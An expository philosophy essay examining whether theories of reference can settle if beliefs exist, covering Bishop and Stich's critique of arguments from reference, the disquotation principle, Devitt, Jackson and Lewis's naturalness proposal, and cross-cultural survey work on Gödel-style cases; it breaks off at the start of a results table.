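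The context in which someone used a word can also help identify a definite referent, as Michael Friedman argues for "simultaneous" in *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity*. Newtonian physicists thought that two events either happen at the same time or do not. According to special relativity, it depends on a frame of reference, roughly a state of motion from which to measure. Friedman suggests that when a Newtonian physicist in a laboratory called two events simultaneous, the word referred to simultaneity in the laboratory's frame, much as "here" refers to the speaker's location. If neither the words nor the setting indicated a frame, "simultaneous" referred to nothing. On this view, the physicist could say many true things while wrongly believing that events simultaneous in one frame are simultaneous in every other. That mistake made little difference in everyday life.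 If two events 1,000 kilometres apart are simultaneous for someone on the ground, they are about three billionths of a second apart for someone flying from one place towards the other at 250 metres per second.

This works for "simultaneous" because a laboratory has a particular state of motion. It would not help with "heavier than", because when a farmer compares two sacks of grain, the sack with more mass also has more weight. It is also unclear how anything in the setting could determine whether Anna's friends meant something separate when they talked about her beliefs.

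Partial reference may allow too many terms to refer. Landig (2014), in *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds*, argues that partial reference faces a milder form of the difficulty causal theories have in explaining why any term fails to refer. If "phlogiston" can partially refer to electrons, chemical potential and whatever else satisfies some of the old claims, it will be hard to find a word that refers to nothing. Requiring a candidate referent to satisfy all the certain assumptions would help.

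### Is every elimination a matter of choice?

If scientists had to choose whether to keep "straight line", perhaps all such verdicts are choices. LaPorte (2003) comes close to this view in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, which opposes the claim that scientists discover the essences of kinds such as water and mammals. LaPorte argues that many sentences scientists supposedly discovered to be true were vague in earlier speakers' language, and that scientists made them true by refining the words. In a review of the book, Levy gives "Whales are not fish" as an example.

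LaPorte may be right that it was once indeterminate whether whales were fish. This would be so if people were certain that fish are finned animals that live in water, but had never settled whether fish must have gills. Even then, it was determinate that cod were fish and that horses were not, and deciding whether fish must have gills would not have changed either fact.

Some eliminations are just as determinate. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. It may be unclear whether some assumptions about Vulcan, such as its size, were part of its definition, but the definition certainly required a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, and there is no such planet. Adding assumptions to a definition that nothing fits cannot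 make anything fit it. Astronomers could have kept saying that Vulcan exists only by dropping an assumption that was certainly part of the definition, and they would then have been using the name for something else.

Quine and Donald Davidson defended a more general indeterminacy. According to Nimtz's *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (2005), they argued that people's use of language is compatible with indefinitely many ways of connecting words with things, and that nothing besides use could determine reference. If they are right, "Vulcan", "atom" and "belief" are all indeterminate, so their argument gives no special reason to doubt that beliefs exist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's claim as less sweeping, since it concerns particular words. To show that "belief" is indeterminate in Field's or Papineau's way, we need evidence about what people treat as certain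 and about what is in their heads. Rivat also proposes judging terms one at a time in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, by asking whether we can specify a term's supposed referent within the range of conditions in which its theory is accurate.

Words from the past are harder to test, because people today may have inherited an earlier choice about what the words mean. Papineau lists witches and caloric among the plausible examples of indeterminacy, yet nearly everyone now says that neither exists, which suggests that nothing satisfies even the assumptions that definitely belong to their definitions. But when people stopped believing in magic powers, they could perhaps have said that witches exist but have no such powers. If so, our confidence that there are no witches comes from a definition that people tightened afterwards. How people used a word around the time of the discovery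 is better evidence. For phlogiston that evidence is mixed, since St John kept the word after accepting most of Lavoisier's chemistry. For "belief", we can still ask people what they would say before psychologists settle how memory works.

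## The step from "does not refer" to "does not exist"

Suppose that philosophers agree on a theory of reference, psychologists find out how memory works, and it turns out that "belief" refers to nothing. Bishop and Stich argue that the further step to "there are no beliefs" needs a defence, even though it seems immediate, and that almost nobody had noticed this. Stich himself took the step for granted in both of his 1991 arguments. Bishop and Stich ask what a philosopher has to show before any theory of reference can support a conclusion about something other than words. They do not object to any particular theory.

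### Three stages

Bishop and Stich divide an argument from reference, or "flight to reference", into three stages:

1. The philosopher adopts a substantive theory of reference, which identifies reference with some particular relation between words and things. Description, causal-historical and mixed theories are all substantive.
2. She uses the theory to conclude that a certain word refers to something, or that it refers to nothing.
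3. From this she draws a conclusion about another subject, such as what exists or which statements are true.

Eliminativism is a claim about what people have in their heads, not about the word "belief". To get from the word to the states, the philosopher needs a principle that connects them. The obvious candidate is the disquotation principle:

∀x (x is an F ↔ "F" refers to x)

Something is an F if and only if the word "F" refers to it. For example, something is a pig if and only if "pig" refers to it. This principle lets us remove the quotation marks and talk about pigs instead of the word "pig".

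Eliminativists and Lycan both rely on it:

| | Eliminativist | Lycan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Folk psychology is a theory, and it is badly wrong | Folk psychology is a theory, and it may well be badly wrong |
| Stage 1: theory of reference | A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that its theory describes | A theoretical term refers to whatever lies at the other end of the causal chain behind its use |
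| Stage 2: conclusion about the word | "Belief" refers to nothing | "Belief" refers to certain inner states that carry information |
| Stage 3: disquotation principle | Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it | Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it |
| Conclusion | There are no beliefs | Those inner states are beliefs, so there are beliefs |

The eliminativist and Lycan use different halves of the principle. The eliminativist needs the claim that "belief" refers to every belief, so that if the word refers to nothing, there are no beliefs. Lycan needs the claim that everything "belief" refers to is a belief.

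### What nobody has shown

Bishop and Stich accept the disquotation principle, and say that no relation between words and things could be reference unless it satisfied the principle. The principle looks too trivial to need a defence, but it is no longer trivial once the philosopher has identified reference with a particular relation, which has happened by the third stage. For the eliminativist, it becomes the claim that something is a belief if and only if it has most of the properties that folk psychology attributes to beliefs. For Lycan, it becomes the claim that something is a belief if and only if a certain causal chain links it to the word "belief". The two sides disagree about both claims.

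Nor can both claims be true. Let D be the relation in the eliminativist's description theory and C the relation in Lycan's causal-historical theory. If both relations satisfy the principle, then for any x:

x is a belief ↔ "belief" bears D to x

x is a belief ↔ "belief" bears C to x

It follows that

"belief" bears D to x ↔ "belief" bears C to x

So D and C would have to connect "belief" with the same things. But if Clouseau's memory works like Network A, and separateness is an important part of the description, C connects "belief" with some of his inner states and D does not. At most one of the two relations, then, satisfies the principle.

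Each side needs only half of the principle, but that doesn't solve the problem. If everything that C connects with "belief" is a belief, and D connects "belief" with every belief, then D must connect "belief" with Clouseau's states after all, because C does.

Bishop and Stich say that they have no idea how one would begin to defend the principle for a substantive theory and that, as far as they know, nobody has tried. They do not claim to have proved that it cannot be done. Stich later added that endlessly many relations between words and things fail to satisfy the principle, so a philosopher cannot assume that a favoured relation does.

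Some of the relations that fail are still useful for working out what people are talking about. Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, imagines someone who believes that conscious beings called Gremlins are responsible for light and for beer production in Ecuador. This person asks a visitor to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes. The visitor can reasonably take "Gremlins" to refer to light, because that makes sense of the request. Light exists, but nobody would conclude that Gremlins do, so a relation can be a good guide to what people are talking about without being a good guide to whether the things they describe exist.

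A philosopher might answer that the disquotation principle is part of what reference is, so a theory of reference does not have to earn it. Bishop and Stich are sceptical of claims like this but willing to grant it, because they think it leads to a dilemma:

- If the principle is part of what reference is, a relation that fails to satisfy it is not reference. The philosopher then has no right to call a relation "reference" until she has shown that it satisfies the principle.
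- If the principle is not part of what reference is, she can call the relation "reference" straight away. But she cannot use the principle until she has shown that the relation satisfies it.

Suppose someone calls a key "the front-door key". If that means the key opens the front door, he has to try it in the lock before he can be sure the name is right. If it only means that the tag says "front door", he can use the name without trying the key, but he still has to try it before he relies on it to get in.

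### From reference to truth

Bishop and Stich make the same objection to Kitcher's account of Priestley. Kitcher was replying to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who had listed successful past theories whose central terms, he said, referred to nothing. The list includes the phlogiston theory and the theory that light consists of waves in an all-pervading ether. Laudan inferred that none of these theories was even approximately true. Philosophers call his argument the pessimistic induction: if so many successful theories were false, the success of today's theories is poor evidence that they are true. Kitcher answered that past scientists often did refer to real things, and said many true things about them in the language of their mistaken theories.

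Bishop and Stich set out Kitcher's reasoning with a slightly simplified example:

1. Priestley said, "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air."
2. On that occasion, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen.
3. Oxygen supports combustion better than ordinary air.
4. So what Priestley said was true.

The first three claims do not mention truth conditions, so the argument needs another premise. A natural choice is that a statement of the form "a is F" is true if and only if "a", as the speaker is using it, refers to something and "F" is true of that thing. Kitcher has to show that this premise holds when "refers" stands for the relation in his theory, even though it looks as obvious as the disquotation principle. On a simple description theory, Priestley's phrase referred to nothing and his statement was not true, so Kitcher's relation and the description theorist's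 cannot both satisfy the premise. Bishop and Stich add that if reference has to satisfy it, Kitcher has not established even the second claim, but only that Priestley's phrase stood in a certain complicated relation to oxygen.

Bishop later argued that if Kitcher's relation satisfies the disquotation principle, then oxygen is dephlogisticated air, and dephlogisticated air exists. Similar reasoning would imply the existence of nineteenth-century physics' ether waves and many other things that scientists have good evidence against. Bishop calls this collection "the metaphysical zoo". If the relation does not satisfy the principle, Kitcher can say that the old words referred to something, but not that the things the old theories described existed.

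Kitcher can avoid this, because the disquotation principle applies to words as we use them ourselves. Bishop restricts a similar principle to words that the speaker understands. The German word "Gift" refers to poison, but it doesn't follow that gifts are poison. Likewise, we can say that Priestley's phrase referred to oxygen on one occasion without saying, in our own words, that dephlogisticated air exists. Cohnitz notes that anyone who uses the phrase for oxygen can say that dephlogisticated air exists, because that only commits them to oxygen. But the distinction between our words and Priestley's doesn't help with "belief", because we still use that word.

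Kitcher suggested to Bishop and Stich that scientists often reason as he does, and they discuss the discovery of Neptune as an example. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was not following its predicted orbit, and most astronomers came to suspect an undiscovered planet beyond it. John Couch Adams in England and Le Verrier in France independently calculated roughly where the planet should be. Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September 1846. That evening, Galle saw Neptune, which looked like a star of the eighth magnitude that was not on his charts.

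The astronomers inferred from some puzzling observations that a planet existed, and from this they predicted where it would appear and how bright it would be. Kitcher infers from how Priestley used a phrase that it referred to oxygen, and from this he concludes that Priestley said something true. If the astronomers' reasoning is acceptable, why isn't Kitcher's?

Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers relied at each step on well-supported theories, including Newton's physics, whereas Kitcher has no comparable theory to take him from reference to truth. Adams predicted that the planet would look at least as bright as a ninth-magnitude star, but he could not have made this true by stipulating it. Kitcher likewise cannot stipulate that his relation makes the right statements true. Bishop and Stich say, however, that they would accept any good argument, even one without a well-confirmed theory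 behind it.

The astronomers could also check their conclusion independently of the reasoning behind it, and the same kind of check later showed that Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan. It is hard to think of a similar check that would show whether Kitcher or a description theorist has identified the relation that matters for truth.

### The deflationary view and Stich's reversal

On the deflationary view of reference, which Field and the philosopher Paul Horwich have defended, there is no more to reference than statements such as "'Pig' refers to pigs". On this view, we have the word "refers" because it is sometimes convenient to talk about words instead of things, not because we have discovered a relation whose nature needs investigating. Since the disquotation principle gives the meaning of "refers", deflationists do not have to show that some further relation satisfies it.

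However, Bishop and Stich point out that a deflationist cannot use the principle to settle any dispute about what exists. Suppose she wants to know whether "belief" refers to the states in Clouseau's head. Lycan would trace a causal chain, and an eliminativist would compare the states with a description. The deflationist can only ask whether the states are beliefs, which is what she wanted to find out. If she then argued that beliefs exist because "belief" refers to something, she would be assuming her conclusion.

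By 2009 Stich was inclined to accept the deflationary view. But the objection to arguments from reference does not depend on that view, because it concerns what defenders of substantive theories have failed to show.

The objection also applies to Stich's own earlier argument, from 1991, that eliminativism may be neither true nor false. This is also an argument from reference. It starts with an account of what makes a theory of reference correct, draws a conclusion about a phrase, and then draws another about whether there are any believers. It needs a link between reference and existence as much as Lycan's does.

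Stich originally held that whether beliefs exist depends on which theory of reference is correct, and he kept this assumption when he came to think there was no correct theory. He rejects it in his 2009 replies, where he writes that he no longer thinks the truth of eliminativism, or of any other claim about what exists, is linked "in any interesting way" to the search for the correct theory of reference. He adds that even if linguists turned out to use exactly one relation and called it "reference", that would be no reason to think it satisfied the disquotation principle, a point he had missed in *Deconstructing the Mind*.

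This change of mind removed one way of arguing for eliminativism and one way of defending beliefs, but it did not make Stich an eliminativist or a defender of beliefs. Jackson still thinks that the right theory of reference matters to questions about existence. In *On determining what there isn't*, Devitt (2009) compares his answers with Stich's. According to Stich, Devitt agrees that philosophers should not settle such questions by appealing to theories of reference, but thinks that Stich gives the wrong reasons.

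Bishop describes another way to decide whether the objects of past scientific theories exist. To find out whether there is an ether, we assume that our current theory of light is true, list everything it uses to explain light, and check whether any item on the list is the ether. If none is, there is no ether, whether or not physicists still use the word.

Some critics suspect that this procedure relies on a theory of reference without mentioning it, because we have to know what "ether" means to answer the questions. Bishop replies that people can understand a word without knowing a theory of reference. If they needed the theory first, nobody could learn a language, because they would have to understand the theory's words before they understood any words. This seems right, and astronomers did not need a theory of reference to decide that Vulcan does not exist.

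But the procedure does not help much with disputed cases, such as whether the electron is phlogiston. Bishop accepts that there are such cases. Putnam imagined discovering that all the animals we call cats are robots, and Bishop is undecided about whether we should then say that cats exist. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, it may be just as hard to say whether he has beliefs.

### Are arguments from reference sound after all?

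Cohnitz replies that nothing is wrong in principle with arguments from reference, because description theories and causal-historical theories already imply the link that Bishop and Stich think is missing. On both kinds of theory, a word can refer only to something that exists. He contrasts them with an imagined theory on which a word can refer to something that does not exist. On that theory, "Pegasus" could refer to a winged horse even though no such horse exists.

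According to Cohnitz, a description theorist should interpret "There are beliefs" as meaning that something fits the description associated with "belief". A causal-historical theorist should interpret it as meaning that something lies at the other end of the right causal chain. In each case, this is also the theory's condition for "belief" to refer to something. So on either theory, "There are beliefs" is true if and only if "belief" refers. One could hold without the other only if someone used one theory to interpret "There are beliefs" and another to decide whether "belief" refers.

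This argument proves less than it seems to, because it would work for any relation. A mapping could connect "black hole" with teacups. If we also use the mapping to interpret "There are black holes", the sentence means that there are teacups. It is then true if and only if the mapping connects "black hole" with something, but the existence of teacups doesn't show that there are black holes. The mapping can't help us show that, because it does not fit what English speakers mean by "black hole". So Cohnitz has shown that *if* a theory of reference is true of our language, its relation satisfies the link. Bishop and Stich can agree, since they already hold that reference has to satisfy the disquotation principle. They want to know why we should think that a particular theory has identified reference correctly.

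Cohnitz has a better answer to this question. Evidence for a theory is also evidence for what the theory implies, so a philosopher with good evidence for a theory of reference does not need separate evidence for the link. Philosophers have some evidence of this kind. Most of them reject the description theory of names because it implies that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt in Kripke's story, although Schmidt is not Gödel. In effect, they are testing the theory against the disquotation principle. Bishop and Stich exaggerate when they say that nobody has tried to defend the principle for a substantive theory, because philosophers do something close to this whenever they test a theory against familiar words.

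A theory that gave the right results for "Gödel", "water", "tiger" and many other words might deserve to be trusted about "belief". Cohnitz thinks our firm conviction that there is no phlogiston could also count as evidence. This would not be circular, because none of the evidence would depend on whether beliefs exist.

In comments that Cohnitz reports, Bishop objected that this method could settle only a few cases. To test a theory of reference on the easy cases, we need some other reliable way of finding out what exists, and it is not obvious that a theory of reference is the best guide to the few cases that remain. Cohnitz answers that these may be the philosophically interesting cases, and that the other methods may fail to settle them.

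Theories of reference can agree on all the easy cases and still disagree about "belief", which is a difficulty for Cohnitz's answer. He thinks it very unlikely that two equally systematic and convincing theories could disagree only about that word. But two description theorists who agree about "water", "tiger" and "phlogiston" can still give separateness different weights in the definition of "belief", and evidence about water or tigers won't show which of them is right.

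Cohnitz reaches a similar conclusion about the arguments for and against eliminativism. If Papineau's doubtful assumptions about beliefs are the only ones that turn out to be false, an eliminativist cannot derive her conclusion from the description theory alone. She also needs a reason for refusing to drop those assumptions.

Lycan's side has a different problem, because it cannot rely on a causal-historical theory alone to show that "belief" refers. An astronomer might posit and name an undetected star to explain strange data that actually came from a measuring error. The name would refer to nothing, and no sensible causal-historical theory implies otherwise. Cohnitz thinks that Lycan's confidence that "belief" refers came from his expectations about psychology, and doubts that Lycan ever made the argument that Bishop and Stich attribute to him.

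Cohnitz adds that Lycan could have used a description theory to give eliminativists much the same answer. He would only have needed to define a belief as an inner state of a sentient being that carries information, and leave out everything else people say about beliefs. The change of theory would then make no difference to the verdict, and Lycan would still have to persuade eliminativists that such a short definition is enough.

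## Attempts to single out one correct reference relation

Several relations between words and things could count as reference, and they give different results for "belief". Michael Devitt, Frank Jackson and David Lewis each suggested a way to pick one out. Devitt would study clear examples of reference to find out what they share. Jackson would look for the relation that lets people tell one another what they think. Lewis suggested that some things are better suited than others to be a word's referent, whatever the speaker has in mind.

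### Devitt's clear examples

Devitt thinks that a theory of reference is correct if it describes the nature of reference, just as a theory of genes is correct if it describes the nature of genes. To find out which relation reference is, he proposes a method with three stages, which Stich quotes:

1. Collect examples that seem uncontroversial. "Jemima" refers to Jemima and "cat" refers to cats. "Jemima" does not refer to Fido, and "cat" does not refer to dogs.
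2. Find out what the examples of reference have in common that the other examples lack.
3. Show that the relation is useful to science.

At the first stage, we should ask whoever is best at recognising examples, which for isotopes and echidnas means scientists. Devitt doubts that anyone is better than ordinary people at recognising examples of reference. But he wants only samples from them, and some of the samples may turn out to be wrong, as people were wrong to count whales as fish. So it does not matter to him if people's tacit theory of reference is false or does not cover the terms of failed theories. At the third stage he relies on linguistics. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he thinks the notion of reference is justified there because it helps explain the conditions under which sentences are true.

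Stich finds this sensible at first sight, but objects that the clear examples fit too many relations. For any finite list of examples, infinitely many relations hold in all of them. We can dismiss most of these as absurdly complicated, but not the relations in the standard description and causal-historical theories:

| Word and thing | Simple description theory | Causal-historical theory |
|---|---|---|
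| "Cat" and cats | Refers | Refers |
| "Cat" and dogs | Does not refer | Does not refer |
| "Gödel" and Gödel, if Schmidt proved the theorem | Does not refer | Refers |
| "Phlogiston" and oxygen | Does not refer | Refers, if chemists attached the word to something in the air that makes burning possible |

Everyday examples like the first two do not help us choose between the theories. Philosophers told them apart by inventing stories, such as Kripke's about Gödel and Putnam's about Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Stich thinks Devitt has to include people's judgements about such stories, and surveys suggest that these judgements differ from person to person.

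Instead of imaginary planets, Devitt could use real speakers with false beliefs. Kripke pointed out that many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered earlier. Hardly anyone would say that these people refer to Dedekind when they use the name "Peano". This is good evidence against a simple description theory.

But it still leaves more than one relation. A speaker might describe Peano as "the person from whom my use of this name ultimately comes", and Peano fits that description. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis argues that a description theory with causal descriptions of this kind works whenever a causal theory does. He adds that causal and descriptive considerations seem to conflict in some puzzling cases. "Phlogiston" looks like one of these cases.

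### Two kinds of jade

The clear examples might also involve more than one reference relation, as Devitt himself expects. He suspects that a description theory is right for "bachelor" and "vixen", and he has long defended a causal-historical theory for many other words.

Stich considers whether it would matter if there were more than one reference relation, and compares reference with jade. Scientists found that the stones experts called jade were two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This created no particular problem, because there are just two kinds of jade. There may also be two kinds of reference.

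The comparison breaks down over disputed examples. If jewellers disagree about whether a green stone is jade, a mineralogist can test it, since a stone is jade if it is either jadeite or nephrite and not otherwise. But a disputed word can have both of the links that fix reference in undisputed cases, and these can lead to opposite answers about whether it refers. "Phlogiston" has causal links with oxygen and also a description that nothing fits, so it refers to something if the causal links fix its reference and to nothing if the description does. Stich says that Devitt's account "doesn't even begin to address" the question of which one fixes it.

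Devitt could try the rule for jade, so that a word refers if either link leads to something real. This would give "phlogiston" a referent, but apparently "Vulcan" too, since something real was disturbing Mercury's orbit and led Le Verrier to use the name. Requiring both links to lead to the same thing would be too strict, because in Kripke's story "Gödel" would then refer to nothing.

A better view is that the correct reference relation for a word depends on how people introduced it. They might have introduced "vixen" by a definition and "gold" by pointing at samples. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" by a description, as Raatikainen thinks, it refers to nothing, which is what most people already say. This is a reasonable answer to Stich's question about "phlogiston". It is less useful for "belief", because nobody knows how that word, or whatever older word it replaced, came into use.

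Stich's objections are a bigger problem for Devitt's theory of reference than for his view of eliminativism, because Devitt thinks philosophers should ask about beliefs without first turning the question into one about the word "belief". Ladyman takes a similar view of phlogiston in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, arguing that the phlogiston theory was partly right about the causal structure of the world and that whether its terms refer is not the key issue for scientific realists.

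### Jackson and the job of language

Jackson, by contrast, wants a theory of reference to help decide what exists. He doesn't insist on one theory as correct in general, and he allows that there may be many notions of reference. But he thinks one of them must be the right one for asking what exists, since otherwise there would also be no answer to whether Venus exists or the big bang happened. He offers a criterion for recognising this relation but not a complete theory of it, which he says would take a book.

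The criterion comes from a view of what language is for. In *Why We Need A-Intensions*, Jackson compares speaking with shrugging and drawing pictures, which also use our bodies to convey information about the world. On his view, people start with thoughts that represent things as being a certain way, and they use language as a code of sounds and marks to make those thoughts public. What each word refers to is part of the code, and because the parts combine, people can convey indefinitely many thoughts. When we ask what exists, the reference relation that matters is the one that lets people convey their thoughts with this code.

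This gives Jackson a good reason to ignore many of the alternatives that Stich called REFERENCE*, since no one could learn what is in the jug from a code that connected "water" with gravel. His criterion might also help with "belief". If people who say "Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed" are conveying that he has a separate state with that content, "belief" refers only to separate states. If they are conveying only that he has the information and acts on it, "belief" refers to more.

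Stich replies that he has often thought through the case for eliminativism without saying or writing anything. He supposes that beliefs belong to a folk theory and that the theory is badly wrong, then asks whether there are no beliefs or whether there are beliefs that the theory misdescribes. Jackson's criterion does not answer this question, because it covers what sounds and marks refer to and Stich has made neither.

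Someone might answer that Stich is still using English words when he thinks. Stich is inclined to agree, since he doubts that anyone could think about folk psychology and its posits without a natural language. But he argues that Jackson cannot give this answer, because on Jackson's view words get their reference from the thoughts they express. Jackson therefore cannot use the reference of "belief" to work out what thoughts about beliefs refer to.

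The same question therefore arises for thoughts. Many relations hold between thoughts and the world, and we need to know which of them matters when we ask what exists. Stich (1992) lists causal co-variation theories, teleological theories, functional-role theories and several others. Roughly, on a causal co-variation theory, a thought is about whatever reliably causes thoughts of that kind. On a functional-role theory, what a thought is about depends on its connections with other thoughts, with perception and with action. Suppose that the states in Clouseau's head reliably cause people to think that he has beliefs, but that people then make inferences that assume the states are separate. The causal co-variation theory might imply that people are thinking about those states, while the functional-role theory might imply that they are thinking about something that does not exist.

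Jackson has a partial reply, which is that thoughts have reasonably determinate contents. If they do, there is a fact about what people are thinking of when they think about beliefs, and the word "belief" inherits its reference from that fact, even if nobody can yet say what it is. This would be enough to reject Stich's old claim that there is no fact of the matter, but it would not settle whether beliefs exist, which is his current complaint. It is also doubtful that thoughts about beliefs are determinate enough, because if people have never settled whether a belief has to be a separate state, their thoughts may be as imprecise on this point as their words.

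Price (1998), in *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism*, finds a circularity in a wider programme that Jackson has led. To find out what something is, philosophers in this programme use Lewis's method for theoretical terms and look for whatever physical thing fills its role. If filling the role just means being what the word refers to, the method relies on reference, so it cannot explain what reference itself is. Price thinks the problem does not arise if the role is causal. Jackson might also avoid it by describing the role of reference in terms of what speakers think and what hearers learn from them, but this would rely on the contents of thoughts, which he has not explained.

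### Lewis and natural referents

Lewis's proposal applies to thoughts as well as words. He was responding to an argument by Putnam about how words in general get their reference.

A description theory explains new words by means of old ones but leaves open how the old words got their reference. One might answer that all the words of a language get their reference together, and that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes true everything the speakers accept. Lewis calls this global descriptivism.

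Putnam saw that global descriptivism makes truth far too easy to achieve. If it were right, eighteenth-century chemists could hardly have been wrong about phlogiston. The claim "There is phlogiston, and every burning thing contains some" is true if "phlogiston" refers to coins and "burning things" to purses with coins in them. A longer theory needs a more contrived interpretation, but some interpretation will always make it true, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things.

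Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might still be false. Lewis finds this incredible, and infers that something besides speakers' theories must limit what their words can refer to. Putnam replies that any proposed limit is just more theory. If we add "Words refer to what causes our use of them" to our theory, some contrived interpretation will make that sentence true as well. Lewis answers that an interpretation must obey the limit itself, not merely make a sentence about it true.

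The limit Lewis favours concerns what words refer to. Some classes, such as pieces of gold, have members that are alike in their nature, while others are jumbles. His example of a jumbled object consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. The chain for cats is long, but the chain for a complete jumble is far longer. We can refer to a jumble if we go out of our way, as Lewis did. But the best interpretation strikes the best balance between the truth of what speakers accept and the naturalness of what their words refer to.

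In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis makes a similar proposal about thoughts. He represents a person's beliefs by the probability C(w) that she gives to each possible way the world might be, w, and her desires by the value V(w) that she gives it. In simplified form, the expected value of an act B, given her evidence E, is

Σ C(w | E and B) × V(w)

and she chooses an act for which this is highest. The difficulty is that very strange beliefs and desires can explain the same choices as ordinary ones. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants ordinary soup and expects to get it. Or perhaps she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and expects to get that. With some made-up numbers:

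| Interpretation of Mary | Soup that stays soup | Soup that turns into a kangaroo | Expected value of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Probability 0.99, value 10 | Probability 0.01, value 0 | 9.9 |
| Strange | Probability 0.01, value 0 | Probability 0.99, value 10 | 9.9 |

Both interpretations predict that Mary will order the soup, and nothing she sees afterwards will favour one over the other. Lewis prefers the ordinary interpretation because it gives her beliefs and desires about more natural things. He can therefore say something about the content of thoughts, where Jackson's criterion doesn't help.

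### Objections to naturalness

Schwarz doubts that naturalness is needed to rule out the kangaroo, because we already assume that other people want roughly the sorts of things we want, and hardly anyone wants soup that turns into a kangaroo. He also asks why the correct referents should be the most natural ones and not the second most natural, if both sets give every sentence the same truth conditions. Lewis would answer that he is inferring the role of naturalness, not stipulating it. Our words obviously have fairly definite referents, so something must limit them, and naturalness seems to him the best candidate. This is a fair argument about words like "cat", where we are already confident of the answer, but it is weaker for "belief", where the answer is what we want to know.

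Schwarz also denies that Lewis held the theory about words. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis warns that he is accepting Putnam's way of setting up the problem and that it would be better to start with thoughts. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claim to have decisive evidence that Lewis did hold the theory, but in *Lewis on magnetism* Schwarz says he is unconvinced. Whether Lewis held it doesn't affect whether the proposal is right.

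Williams (2007) makes a stronger case for the proposal by deriving it from Lewis's account of simplicity. Scientists prefer simpler theories, and for Lewis a theory is simple if it is short when stated in terms of natural properties. A theory of what words refer to should meet the same standard, so it should favour natural referents. But Williams describes conditions under which the proposal picks the wrong referents. Schwarz similarly doubts that it rules out interpretations on which everything we say is about numbers, since numbers and their relations may not be especially unnatural.

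A more recent criticism is that the proposal requires too much metaphysics. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) accepts Lewis's preference for causal descriptions and his rejection of global descriptivism, but not his appeal to natural properties. It favours "a less gung-ho realism" and seeks another constraint on reference. Anyone who doubts that the world is divided into more and less natural classes will share this reservation.

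### What naturalness would imply for "phlogiston" and "belief"

If we accept the proposal, we can use it to choose between the possible referents of "phlogiston". Oxygen is a natural kind, whereas the gas left in a jar after a candle goes out is a mixture, so naturalness favours Stich's candidate over Papineau's. Electrons are more natural still. But because naturalness can make up for some lack of fit, the proposal also makes it easier for "phlogiston" to refer to something. To keep his verdict that phlogiston does not exist, Lewis must also require a minimum level of fit, and naturalness does not determine what that minimum is.

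Two candidates, such as electrons and chemical potential, could also tie. In his papers of the early 1970s, Lewis held that a word with two equally good candidates names neither. By 1984 he thought that such a word refers equally to both, citing Field's example of "mass". He accepted that the balance between fit and naturalness is vague and that some indeterminacy would remain.

*Reference Magnetism* suggests that we can get many of the same results without adding a limit to the theory of reference, because people who use words like "tiger" already mean to talk about a more or less natural class of things. Phlogiston chemists likewise thought that a single substance escaped from everything that burned. On this view, being a natural kind is one more claim in the description of phlogiston, and we again have to decide how much it counts.

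On this proposal, the verdict on "belief" would depend partly on what psychologists discover. If the states that carry information and guide action form a natural kind, as Lycan expects, that would favour them as the referent of "belief", even if people were wrong to think that they were separate. If the states turn out to have little in common, they are a weaker candidate and the eliminativist has a better case.

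This is attractive because neither side can decide what psychologists will find. But nobody knows how to measure the naturalness of a psychological state by the length of its definition in physics. Lewis also concedes that brief stages of rabbits seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all, so naturalness may not help much when the candidates are similar. And we can only use it to compare candidates that exist. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, the states he has are the only candidates, and the dispute is about whether those states fit well enough to be beliefs.

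## What surveys show about judgements of reference

For about thirty years, philosophers tested theories of reference against imaginary cases mostly by consulting their own judgements and those of their colleagues. Nearly all of them agreed with Kripke that people who have heard only that Gödel proved a theorem would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, even if Schmidt had really proved it. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004) asked students in two countries about this case.

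The four philosophers predicted that Western students would agree with Kripke more often than Chinese students would. Richard Nisbett and other cultural psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and that Westerners pay more attention to causes, and the causal-historical theory makes a name's reference depend on a causal chain.

### Gödel and Attila

Thirty-one Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, which teaches in English, read four short stories in English. One was Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt, in which a character called John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who took the credit. In another story with the same plot, a Chinese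 astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, stole a method for timing the solstices.

The remaining two stories are more relevant to elimination, because nobody in them fits the description. Kripke had pointed out that the prophet Jonah might have existed even if no one did any of the things the Bible says he did. In the students' version, German schoolchildren learn that Attila drove the Romans from Germany and founded the country, but none of this is true. The legend grew out of tales about Raditra, a gentle nobleman who ruled a small area in what is now Poland, and over the centuries "Raditra" turned into "Attila". When a German student says that Attila drove out the Romans, is she talking about Raditra or about a fictional person?

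Each causal-historical answer earned one point, so a student could score from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories. The mean scores were:

| Stories | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
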